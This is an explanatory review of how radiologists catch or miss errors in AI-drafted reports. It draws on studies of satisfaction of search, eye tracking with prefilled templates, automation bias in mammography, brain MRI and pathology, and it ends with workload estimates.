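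Some of the errors that remained were hard to spot, such as a signed note that described a "grown mass" where the doctor had said "groin mass". Others were obvious. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a row of question marks for the doctor to replace, and 16 of the 217 signed notes (7.4%) still contained one. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant. A doctor who reads the note even once should notice the question marks, so some doctors were probably signing without reading.

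Careful readers also miss errors. In a sample of 33 notes, two annotators whose only task was to find discrepancies each missed about a fifth of the errors the other marked. Most of the errors that only one of them found were small changes to ordinary words.

None of the 217 notes was a radiology report, but Zhou and colleagues cite a radiology audit by Basma and colleagues. Basma's team found major errors in 23% of breast-imaging reports made with speech recognition and in 4% of those a transcriptionist typed from conventional dictation. The difference matters because many radiologists now dictate straight into the report and correct the text themselves, without a transcriptionist.

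The study doesn't measure how often signed notes name the wrong side of the body, because Zhou and colleagues had no category for body location. They acknowledge that this caused some confusion in the marking. Their category for short common words may also have hidden errors of negation. In one raw transcript, the software added a "no" that negated the doctor's finding of a blocked bile duct. Swapped sides and stray negatives are among the errors that matter most in a radiology report, so a department that wants to know how often it makes them will have to look for them separately.

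### Where the comparison with AI drafts breaks down

An attending usually knows who wrote a preliminary report and roughly how good that person is. 2 Minute Medicine (2015) summarises a study in which residents (doctors still training in radiology) missed 8.6% of critical findings on CT and MRI scans, while fellows, who are further along, missed 4.8%. Residents were particularly likely to miss new bleeding and new strokes, so an attending can look harder for those when a resident wrote the report. Seniority is only a rough guide, though. Dean and colleagues found no significant link between a trainee's year and the discrepancy rate, perhaps because senior trainees took the harder scans. *Preliminary Reports in the Emergency Department* examined 65,780 such reports and found that residents had error rates similar to those of attendings reading outside their specialty.

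A department can learn an AI system's typical errors in the same way, by measuring which findings it misses and which it makes up. These errors may be easier to learn than those of a rota of 11 trainees, since every draft comes from the same model. But the measurements may go out of date when the vendor changes the model, and a radiologist who hasn't seen the local figures has little basis for knowing which errors to expect. A trainee who is unsure can also say so, in the report or in person, and the attending can ask what the trainee saw. A drafting system of the kind used at Northwestern only puts finished sentences into a template.

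Trainees also learn from an attending's edits. Verdone and colleagues designed their system to turn those edits into feedback, and the residents who tried it rated most of the comments helpful. Correcting an AI draft improves that one report, but unless the developer collects the edits and retrains the model, the same error can recur the next day and another radiologist will have to catch it.

The most important difference may be in the kind of error. Most of the trainee errors that reviewers catch are omissions, which made up 45 of the 56 serious discrepancies in Nottingham. In Toronto, *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* lists 23 missed findings and four false alarms. AI drafts can err more by adding findings that aren't there. In Seoul, AIRead missed fewer lung opacities than the hospital's radiologists did but reported more that the CT didn't show.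 O´Kane and colleagues describe a similar pattern in notes of conversations between doctors and patients, where AI systems omitted less than clinicians did but invented more. An attending who has spent years adding what trainees left out has had less practice at deleting a confident description of something that isn't there.

Dictated text is a poor model for the opposite reason, because many of its errors are obvious from the text alone. The software in the study by Zhou and colleagues turned "serial" into "cereal" and a Toyota Camry into "an Academy", and a doctor can catch these without remembering the patient. An AI draft that puts a pneumonia in the wrong lung usually reads as smoothly as one that names the correct lung.

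## Reading images with a report already written

A radiologist reading a chest X-ray without a draft report has to search the whole image for abnormalities. With a draft on the screen, the radiologist may be tempted to check only the places it mentions, and could miss a nodule that the draft omitted.

**Omission blindness** is the tendency to miss what a draft leaves out because attention goes to what it includes. Much of the reason to expect it is an older problem, in which finding one abnormality makes a radiologist more likely to miss another. A general statement in the draft, such as "The lungs are otherwise clear", helps only a little, because to check it properly the radiologist must still search both lungs from top to bottom, which is the work the draft seemed to save.

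### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists described this problem in the 1960s and called it **satisfaction of search** because they thought the search feels finished once a reader has found something that explains the image. About 30 years passed before anyone tested that explanation. The problem may account for up to a third of some kinds of reading error, according to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021).

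Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, set the pattern for later experiments. They took chest X-rays with real abnormalities and added a simulated lung nodule to a copy of each. The two versions were otherwise identical, so any drop in detection had to come from the nodule. Radiologists were substantially less accurate at detecting the real abnormalities when the nodule was there.

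*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using photographs of forests instead of medical images. In the experiment, 18 radiologists searched for semi-transparent faces hidden in the photographs, spending an average of 30 seconds on each picture. They found 68.5% of the faint faces when there was nothing else to find, but 50.0% when the picture also contained a face that was easy to see. The sample was less than half the size the researchers needed for a reliable test, but 60 people with no medical training showed the same pattern (58.3% and 48.1%).

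The results for chest X-rays have changed over time. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, repeated the experiment with 20 radiologists and 64 digital images. The added nodule mainly made radiologists more reluctant to report anything else, whereas on film it had made them worse at telling abnormal from normal. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, tested radiologists near the end of a working day and also found fewer correct findings and fewer false alarms. An unreported abnormality is just as bad for the patient either way, but an instruction to search harder won't help if the radiologist saw the abnormality and decided not to mention it, as a reluctant radiologist may have done.

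Some published estimates are also too high. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* quotes a later paper by Berbaum's group in which the effect was not statistically significant across all cases. The group's later analyses often kept only cases in which the reader found the added nodule first. This exaggerates the effect because the real abnormalities that readers find first are usually easy ones. Dropping those cases leaves the hard ones, so detection looks worse even if the nodule made no difference. The 1990 experiment avoided this problem by counting every case, and Hollingworth and colleagues corrected for it. Among pictures where their radiologists found the easy face first, they found 47.4% of the faint faces, compared with the 66.3% expected if the easy face had made no difference.

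### How radiologists miss the second abnormality

The original explanation was that readers stop too early. For years the evidence seemed to be against it, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* treats it as disproved. In an early experiment, radiologists spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. But total time can hide a change in how readers divide it across the images. Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2012), in *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, added nodules to chest CT scans. According to Hollingworth and colleagues, readers then spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest of the scan. In the forest pictures, radiologists who had found only the easy face stopped after about 21 seconds in total, compared with 32 seconds when they had missed a faint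 face that was the only one in the picture.

Stopping early can't be the whole cause, because radiologists often look at the abnormality they miss. In one chest X-ray study that Adamo and colleagues describe, readers' eyes had rested on about 90% of the missed abnormalities. One possible reason is that the first finding takes up attention and memory, leaving less for recognising the next. In laboratory searches for letters on a screen, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared after they found it. Another possible reason is that finding one thing makes people readier to notice similar things. In a simulated baggage search, people were better at finding a second dangerous item when it resembled the first. On this explanation, a radiologist who has just confirmed a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) would be less ready to recognise a small round nodule.

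A draft that covers the chest region by region works rather like a checklist, but a department shouldn't assume that it protects against omissions. In an early trial, a checklist didn't reduce readers' tendency to miss further abnormalities after finding one, but the readers had to turn away from the image to use it. In *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues therefore had readers say the checklist aloud. This didn't reduce the tendency either, though it may help students organise their search.

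Talking about the image itself may help more. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues had 20 observers describe what they were looking at while they read 58 chest X-rays. Adamo and colleagues report that the satisfaction of search effect was smaller than usual, perhaps because the observers searched more deliberately. If so, a radiologist who silently edits a draft may lose some of the benefit of dictating. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't involve drafts.

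### When a machine supplies the first finding

The closest test of a machine-supplied first finding used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on an image. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum and Caldwell gave readers marks that pointed only to real nodules. The effect on the reading of other abnormalities was about the same size as in earlier experiments without marks. Readers were also somewhat more reluctant to report other abnormalities, which Berbaum and Caldwell think may mean that they searched less, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The comparison is across separate experiments, and readers saw marks on images rather than sentences in a report. Still, the result doesn't suggest that the problem disappears when a machine finds the first abnormality.

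A radiologist working without a draft may also find an obvious effusion and then miss a faint nodule. A draft that mentions only the effusion therefore adds to excess survival only if it makes the radiologist more likely to miss the nodule.

A draft could do that in at least three ways, though none has been tested directly with drafts. It could mention a true finding that the radiologist would have missed, which then distracts from the next one. It could describe a finding that isn't there, which takes up the radiologist's time and attention. Or it could lower the radiologist's expectations. In an experiment that Adamo and colleagues describe, people who expected a second target kept searching longer, and "the lungs are otherwise clear" gives the radiologist reason not to expect one. A draft might also help, because a radiologist who doesn't have to write up the effusion has more attention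 to spare.

### What eye tracking shows about prefilled reports

In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025; published in *Radiology* in 2026), Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues recorded where readers looked when part of the report was already complete. The eight readers, none yet a board-certified radiologist, worked at University Hospital Aachen in Germany. Four were novices, two of them final-year medical students and two residents early in their training. The other four were residents who had finished their X-ray training and had reported an average of about 4,500 chest X-rays each.

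Each reader reported the same 35 bedside chest X-rays from intensive care three times, at least two weeks apart. In the first session, they typed free text using keyboard shortcuts. In the second, they filled in a template with menus for an enlarged heart and congestion, and for effusion, opacity and collapse of lung tissue on each side. In the third, an AI model had already filled in the template, and the readers could change its entries. The researchers told the readers that the model was a work in progress and might make mistakes.

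| Measure per X-ray | Readers | Free text | Empty template | Prefilled template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting time | Novices | 114 s | 51 s | 31 s |
| | More experienced | 62 s | 24 s | 19 s |
| Gaze resting on the image | Novices | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| | More experienced | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |
| Gaze resting on the report | Novices | 13.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.1 s |
| | More experienced | 9.2 s | 3.9 s | 4.2 s |
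| Agreement with experts (κ) | Novices | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| | More experienced | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The last measure, Cohen's κ, compares each reader's entries with the majority vote of six expert radiologists. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Most of the time saved came from the template itself. Average reporting time fell from 88 seconds with free text to 37 with the empty template and 25 with the prefilled one. For the more experienced readers, prefilling the template saved about five seconds, which was not statistically significant. Free text might have been quicker if the readers had dictated instead of typing.

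Khoobi and colleagues conclude that structured reporting guides attention towards the image. The image's share of readers' gaze did rise, from about 61% with free text to 68% with the prefilled template, but the time they spent looking at it fell from 18.2 seconds to 7.6. The fall was almost entirely among novices, while more experienced readers looked at the image for about as long in every mode. The AI's entries did not clearly change where readers looked, since no gaze measure differed significantly between the empty and prefilled templates. However, with eight readers, the study could have detected only a large difference, and novices' time on the image almost halved between the empty template and the prefilled one.

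Some of the prefilled entries were wrong, since the model alone scored a κ of 0.81 against the experts' majority on these X-rays. Khoobi and colleagues don't count the wrong entries or say how many the readers corrected, so nobody can calculate the errors' survival rate from their results. The readers were not simply accepting the model's entries, because they would have scored 0.81 by submitting them unchanged, and they scored 0.71. On balance, their edits moved the reports away from the experts' view, perhaps because six of the eight readers had little trust in the model.

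Sensitivity, the share of real findings that readers reported, rose from 84% with free text to 90% with the prefilled template. Specificity, the share of absent findings that they correctly left out, rose from 73% to 77%. The readers all saw the same X-rays and used the reporting modes in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain. Khoobi and colleagues doubt this explanation because accuracy hardly changed between the first two sessions.

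These scores barely measure omission blindness, because they cover only the findings on the template. The template had no field for a nodule, a pneumothorax or a broken rib, so missing one did not lower a reader's score. The gaze maps are more worrying, because with either template readers tended to look less at structures outside the lungs and heart and at the tops of the lungs, where a small pneumothorax or a half-hidden nodule often is. This happened even with an empty template, so a list of questions may be enough to narrow the search, even if no machine has answered them.

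### Errors repeated from earlier reports

Radiologists already read the patient's previous report before writing a new one. *Radiologic errors past present and future* (Berlin, 2014) lists the "alliterative" error among the reasons for wrong diagnoses. The term usually refers to a radiologist repeating a colleague's mistake after reading the earlier report, which some call satisfaction of report. If a colleague called a shadow a scar in last month's report, the next radiologist is more likely to do the same. If the colleague didn't mention the shadow, the next radiologist has one less reason to look for it.

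With an AI draft, as with an earlier report, the radiologist reads a conclusion before reaching their own. An earlier report is easier to set aside because it describes a different examination and the radiologist still has to write a new report. A draft describes the current image and needs only a signature. Radiologists therefore seem more likely to repeat a draft's conclusion, although there is no direct comparison to confirm this.

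An earlier signed report and a new AI draft can also reinforce each other. Suppose a model misses a nodule on Monday and the radiologist signs the draft. When the patient has another X-ray on Thursday, the same model may well miss the nodule again for the same reason. The signed report and the new draft then both describe the lungs as clear because the model made the same error twice and the first review didn't catch it, but their agreement looks like a second opinion. A department can reduce this risk by recording in the signed report that it began as an AI draft.

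### Images first or draft first

In draft-first review, the radiologist reads the draft and checks each statement against the image. In images-first review, the radiologist searches the image and settles on a list of findings before reading the draft, then compares the list with the text. No published study seems to have compared the two methods using AI drafts.

Images-first reading is practical in at least one large screening programme. Conti, Capetti and colleagues, in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, describe the MASAI trial of AI in mammography, in which radiologists read each examination first without the software's marks and then with them. Radiologists detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 with standard reading. The reading workload fell by almost half because most examinations needed one reader instead of two. Both the software's marks and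 its sorting of patients by risk could have raised detection, so the trial can't show what the order of reading contributed. *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends surveying the whole image systematically before concentrating on the main finding, but doesn't base this advice on a test.

The Aachen figures allow a rough estimate of how much time images-first review would add. The more experienced readers took 19 seconds per X-ray with the prefilled template. When they wrote free text, they looked at the image for about 12 seconds. Adding a separate search of that length would bring the total to about 31 seconds, which is half the time they took to type free text but longer than the 24 seconds they took to fill in an empty template. A radiologist who reviews 50 such X-rays a day would spend about ten more minutes on them. Searching a CT scan with hundreds of slices takes far longer,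 so images-first review could use up most of the time that drafting saves.

The table gives the errors that each order should let through. These are inferences from the experiments above and from what each task requires.

| Error in the draft | Draft first | Images first |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated finding | Survives when the spot is ambiguous and the radiologist looks there expecting to see it | Less likely to survive, because the radiologist has already looked and not reported it |
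| Misplaced finding | Survives when the rest of the sentence fits what the radiologist sees | Survives when the radiologist remembers the finding but not the side |
| Omission | Survives when the radiologist checks the statements and stops | Survives when the radiologist misses the finding unaided, or sees it and forgets it while reading the draft |

Radiologists who review the images first may forget findings by the time they read the draft, particularly when the report is long. They can avoid this by dictating a few words for each finding before opening the draft ("effusion left base, nodule right apex"). These notes also protect against left-right errors, because the radiologist can check the draft against them. In a system like Northwestern's, where the draft appears only when the radiologist selects a template, the radiologist can search the images before selecting one.

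Reviewing the images before the draft can also reduce accuracy, because a radiologist who has already decided that an X-ray is normal may dismiss a draft that correctly reports an abnormality. The Aachen readers' edits suggest that people reject correct entries even when they see them from the start.

A department could also use the AI to review the images only after the radiologist has written a report. RSNA's *Collaborative AI Targets Perceptual Misses in Chest Radiography* describes CoRaX, an experimental system that combines the radiologist's report with eye-tracking data to catch missed findings. Used this way, the software checks for omissions but saves no writing time, because the radiologist doesn't get a draft.

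### A correct effusion and a missing nodule

For example, a 60-year-old man who is short of breath might have an X-ray that shows a small left pleural effusion and a faint nodule near the top of the right lung, partly behind a rib. The draft reads: "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal. The lungs are otherwise clear."

A radiologist who starts with the draft looks at the base of the left lung, sees that fluid has blunted the sharp corner there, and accepts the sentence. The radiologist then checks the edges of both lungs for a pneumothorax, passing close to the nodule but looking for a thin line rather than a round shadow. Checking the heart takes a second. All three statements so far have been correct, and the effusion explains why the man is short of breath. For the last sentence, the radiologist sweeps their eyes across both lungs. They may never look behind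 the rib, or may look straight at the nodule and take it for part of the rib.

If the radiologist starts with the image, the effusion is still the easiest thing to see, so they will probably find it first. Satisfaction of search can then make them miss the nodule, just as it could before AI. But they have not yet read that the lungs are clear, so they have to judge that for themselves. If they note the nodule, the draft's last sentence is plainly wrong and easy to correct. If they miss it, the draft matches everything they found, which may reassure them enough to stop looking.

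The detection rates from the forest pictures can illustrate this, though the rates for real nodules will differ. Among 100 patients like this man, radiologists would miss about 32 nodules without the effusion and 50 with it. They would miss those 50 even with images-first review, since the effusion is in the image with or without a draft. Suppose that draft-first review raises the number to 60. The survival rate is then 60%, but the excess survival is 10 percentage points, and changing the reading order could be expected to recover at most those ten nodules.

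## How wrong AI advice changes radiologists' decisions

A radiologist who relies too much on an AI system can make two kinds of error. A **commission error** is giving up a correct judgement for the system's incorrect one, and an **omission error** is missing something because the system didn't flag it. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) take these terms from earlier research by Mosier and colleagues in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*.

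Radiologists make a commission error when they sign a draft that reports a nonexistent pneumothorax or places a right-sided pneumonia on the left. They make an omission error when they sign a draft that leaves out a nodule they would have seen on their own. A false normal statement, such as "No pneumothorax" when there is one, has features of both, because the radiologist accepts a false statement and the report misses an abnormality.

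In the experiments below, the advice consisted of ratings, marks on images or short explanations, not full draft reports. But the researchers knew which advice was wrong, and in several experiments the same people also read the same images without AI, the comparison needed to measure excess survival.

### Wrong ratings and false marks

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale for breast findings. Each mammogram was shown with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

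| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns is probably larger than the harm from wrong advice. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not measure the radiologists' accuracy without AI. Correct suggestions probably raised the percentages in the first column, since a radiologist who can't decide between two categories may choose the one the AI suggests. The columns also cover different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder. If very experienced radiologists would have rated 65% of those 12 correctly on their own (an invented figure), wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points, not 37.

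Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

A small experiment on brain scans tested an error closer to a fabricated finding. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without software that marks aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery). On some scans, the software had marked a harmless variation in the arteries. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false marks. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. These figures show suspicion rather than false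 reports, because a reader who no longer calls a scan unremarkable has not necessarily diagnosed an aneurysm. They still suggest that an experienced radiologist who can check a specific spot is much harder to mislead than a beginner.

### Cancers that the AI didn't mark

Experience protected readers less when the AI missed something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial product that marks suspicious areas and scores them out of 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cases in which the product had missed the cancer and another 14 in which it had marked a harmless area.

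On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A typical reader therefore found 10 of the 14 alone, but only five or six with the software. If one treats each missing mark as an omission in a draft, the survival rate is about 61%. The same readers missed about 29% of these cancers unaided, so the excess survival is about 32 percentage points. (These figures compare medians, so they are approximate.)

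Readers raised fewer false alarms with the AI's false marks than without the AI, the opposite of the effect in the aneurysm experiment. Specificity on those 14 cases rose from 21% to 39%. The software's scores may explain this, since a low score could reassure a reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone. Only two did so when they could see the software's three marks, which had low scores of 35, 35 and 10.

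But another explanation is possible, because everyone read without AI first. By the second round, readers may have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious, which would lead them to find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms whatever the software showed. Their results on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help separate the two explanations.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers interpret this as reduced search effort. But over a 30-second reading, the difference is about one fixation in 14, which seems too small to explain why sensitivity almost halved. The rate also doesn't show where readers looked. Some may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it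 because the software hadn't marked it. If so, telling radiologists to search more thoroughly would not be enough.

The average fixation also shortened, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but accounts of the study differ on which cases this happened in. AuntMinnie reports it for cases where the AI missed a cancer, while Taib and colleagues' own abstract and Hall report it for cases with false marks.

Changing where radiologists look can help when the AI is right. Gommers and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The same habit would make it harder to find a cancer that the AI left unmarked.

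A department can't assume that its best radiologists are safe from wrong advice. Roy and colleagues describe a study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which older marking software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers least able to tell cancer from normal tissue. It lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points among the six readers best able to do so, who had more correct judgements to lose.

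### Advice before or after the radiologist's own rating

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan tested whether seeing the AI's rating later helps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three phases at least a month apart: without AI, with AI ratings, and with AI ratings plus a heatmap (a coloured overlay showing which areas most influenced the model). The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, making them wrong but still plausible.

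The radiologists saw half of the altered AI ratings before giving their own, and followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). They saw the other half after giving their own, and changed a correct rating towards the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). The least experienced pair followed wrong ratings they saw first in 41.7% of readings, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced pair.

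The two overall rates look almost equal, but they measure slightly different things. When the AI's rating came first, a radiologist who would have chosen the wrong category anyway could still count as biased, which raises the rate. When it came second, only a change from a correct answer counted, and the 180 readings presumably include some in which the radiologist's first answer was already wrong, which lowers the rate. So the experiment doesn't prove that order makes no difference. But forming an opinion first isn't enough protection, because these radiologists often abandoned correct opinions they had already recorded. In the images-first review of drafts described earlier, a radiologist's own notes help only if the radiologist is willing to trust them over the draft.

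Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and a working AI system should be wrong much less than 30% of the time. The researchers don't present their rates as estimates for ordinary screening.

### When explanations help and when they persuade

Adding heatmaps roughly halved both rates in the Milan experiment.

| When radiologists saw the wrong AI rating | Followed it without a heatmap | Followed it with a heatmap |
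|---|---|---|
| Before giving their own | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After giving their own | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The true benefit of heatmaps may be smaller. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that heatmaps multiplied the odds of bias by 0.56 when the AI came first and by 0.61 when it came second. Applying these ratios to the rates without heatmaps gives a bias rate of about 24% in both cases, a reduction of roughly a third. If the radiologists went through the phases in the order listed, they had also read every mammogram twice before they saw a heatmap, and may have become warier of the AI for reasons unrelated to heatmaps.

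An experiment that only compares two kinds of explanation can't show whether explaining wrong advice makes it more or less harmful, because doctors might have done better or worse with no explanation. The Milan experiment avoids this problem because its radiologists also saw wrong ratings without a heatmap. But they were all breast specialists judging ratings that were off by a single category, so the benefit may not extend to other doctors or to larger errors.

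Written explanations seem riskier than heatmaps. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment by Song and colleagues in Seoul. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions and written rationales from language models, and the researchers scored the quality of each rationale. Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, a model wrongly diagnosed a chest wall mass as a synovial sarcoma and supported this with a detailed description of the CT scan, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

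An explanation probably helps when it makes an error easier to see. A heatmap that highlights irrelevant tissue gives the radiologist a reason to doubt the rating, while a fluent paragraph can be convincing without giving the radiologist anything to check. However, Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows which areas influenced the model's output but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

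The nearest equivalent of a heatmap for a draft report would be a link from each sentence to the part of the image it describes. These links could expose a fabricated or misplaced finding, but not an omission, because an omitted finding has no sentence to link.

### Agreeing with an error is different from being harmed by it

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as an AI might have made that error without it. Some researchers still count every such match as automation bias, as does *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents. A trial in pathology, where doctors diagnose disease from tissue slides, shows how much the distinction between AI-caused errors and errors doctors would have made anyway matters.

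Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists each diagnose 658 lung cases with and without an AI prediction, four weeks apart. The pathologists were randomly assigned to have the AI first or second. This gave 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it.

The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses. These 120 came from only 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists. The final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120 (77.5%), but in 81 of those 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only the other 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm, a change from a correct diagnosis to the AI's incorrect one.

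In the terms used for drafts, the survival rate is 77.5% but the excess survival is at most 10 percentage points, assuming the pathologists made the same mistakes as the AI in those 81 diagnoses. The AI and the pathologists mostly failed on the same difficult cases.

Harm was rare mainly because the AI was rarely wrong, so the low rate doesn't show that these pathologists were good at resisting bad advice. At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses can have been correct without AI: the 12 that changed, the 26 that were correct despite the wrong prediction, and one that was wrong in some other way. The pathologists therefore gave up at least three in ten of the correct diagnoses that the AI contradicted, which is close to the rate in Milan. If the AI had been wrong in 10% of cases instead of 2.3%, and the pathologists had responded in the same way, harm would have risen from about 0.2% of diagnoses to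 1%.

Some of the 12 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because doctors who read the same slide twice sometimes reach different diagnoses. Across the trial, 32 diagnoses went from correct to incorrect when pathologists had AI assistance, and 20 of those did not meet the definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Another 477 diagnoses went from incorrect to correct.

Doctors can change their answers after seeing AI advice for different reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some residents said they revised their mammogram ratings because the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and others said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Residents who defer to the AI without looking at the mammogram again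 have no chance of noticing that it is wrong.

### Why people skip laborious checks

**Verification complexity** is the amount of work needed to check whether a machine's output is right. Roy and colleagues cite research that links greater verification complexity to more automation bias, even when people have only one task to do. (Complacency while people handle several tasks at once is a related problem.)

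A simple model helps to explain this. Suppose that a radiologist checks a statement only when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is how likely the radiologist thinks the statement is to be wrong, *L* is how bad it would be to sign it if it were, and *c* is the effort of checking. Nobody works this out for each sentence, but people may behave roughly as if they did. As a model becomes more reliable, *p* falls. Radiologists would then stop checking the most laborious statements first, unless an error in them would be especially serious.

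Statements in a draft vary a great deal in how much work they take to check.

| Statement in the draft | What the radiologist must do to check it |
|---|---|
| "Heart size is normal" | Compare the width of the heart with the width of the chest |
| "Small right apical pneumothorax" | Enlarge one area and look for the edge of the lung |
| "Nodule unchanged since March" | Open the earlier examination, find the same nodule and measure it on both |
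| "No other abnormality" (CT scan) | Search every slice |

The last check is the one a busy radiologist has most reason to skip, and the only one that can catch an omission. Verification complexity therefore gives a reason, independent of satisfaction of search, to expect omissions to survive review. A department could reduce *c* for some statements, for instance by having software open the earlier scan at the right slice, but it is hard to see how to do this for "No other abnormality".

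The same idea may explain why radiologists followed so many wrong BI-RADS ratings. Checking a rating properly means assessing the mammogram and choosing a category, which is the entire task. This is an inference, because none of the experiments above varied how much effort checking took.

### From a single rating to a page of draft text

Readers miss more when the AI misses something, and this is the result most likely to carry over to drafts. The radiologist has to find the abnormality alone whether the AI fails to mark a cancer on a mammogram or fails to mention a nodule in a draft. A draft may be worse, because it often adds that everything else is normal. But the readers in Taib and colleagues' study were looking for one disease on images chosen to include many AI errors, so the 32-point excess is not an estimate for chest X-rays.

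The results on commission errors apply less well to AI-drafted reports. A radiologist can't disprove a BI-RADS category by looking at one spot, because the category is a judgement. A fabricated pneumothorax is a claim about a particular place, so it is more like the false aneurysm marks that very experienced readers resisted. Radiologists with enough experience should therefore find a fabricated finding easier to reject than a wrong rating. They may more readily follow words such as "mild" or "suspicious for malignancy", which are closer to ratings.

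Readers in these experiments had to give their own answer, even if they copied the AI's, whereas radiologists can accept a sentence in a draft without making any decision about it. Draft sentences also usually have no score. If low scores helped readers dismiss false marks on mammograms, radiologists reviewing drafts won't have that help.

A draft report also contains many statements, most of them true. Dratsch and colleagues started with 10 correct suggestions so that radiologists would trust the system, and several accurate sentences at the top of a draft might likewise lead radiologists to trust the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent text strengthens automation bias, but reports no direct test among the studies it covers. Song and colleagues' result for written rationales is consistent with this idea. But one obvious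 error in a draft could make the radiologist suspicious of every other sentence.

Labelling text as AI-written may not make radiologists more careful. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced the clinicians' accuracy whichever label it had.

The largest gap in this evidence is that none of these experiments tested what radiologists do when the AI describes a real abnormality correctly but puts it on the wrong side. Their results therefore can't show how often a radiologist would sign a report with that error.

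## Workload, reading speed and fatigue

When AI drafts save radiologists time, a department can let them finish earlier, have them look longer at each image, or give them more cases. Many departments will probably choose more cases. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, put the growth in radiology workload at 10–12% a year, with no matching growth in staff.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 X-rays in a shift and spends 189 seconds on each, or 160 seconds with a draft. (These are roughly the averages from Northwestern.)

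| | X-rays read | Seconds per X-ray | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without drafts | 100 | 189 | 5 h 15 min |
| With drafts, same number of cases | 100 | 160 | 4 h 27 min |
| With drafts, same hours | 118 | 160 | 5 h 15 min |

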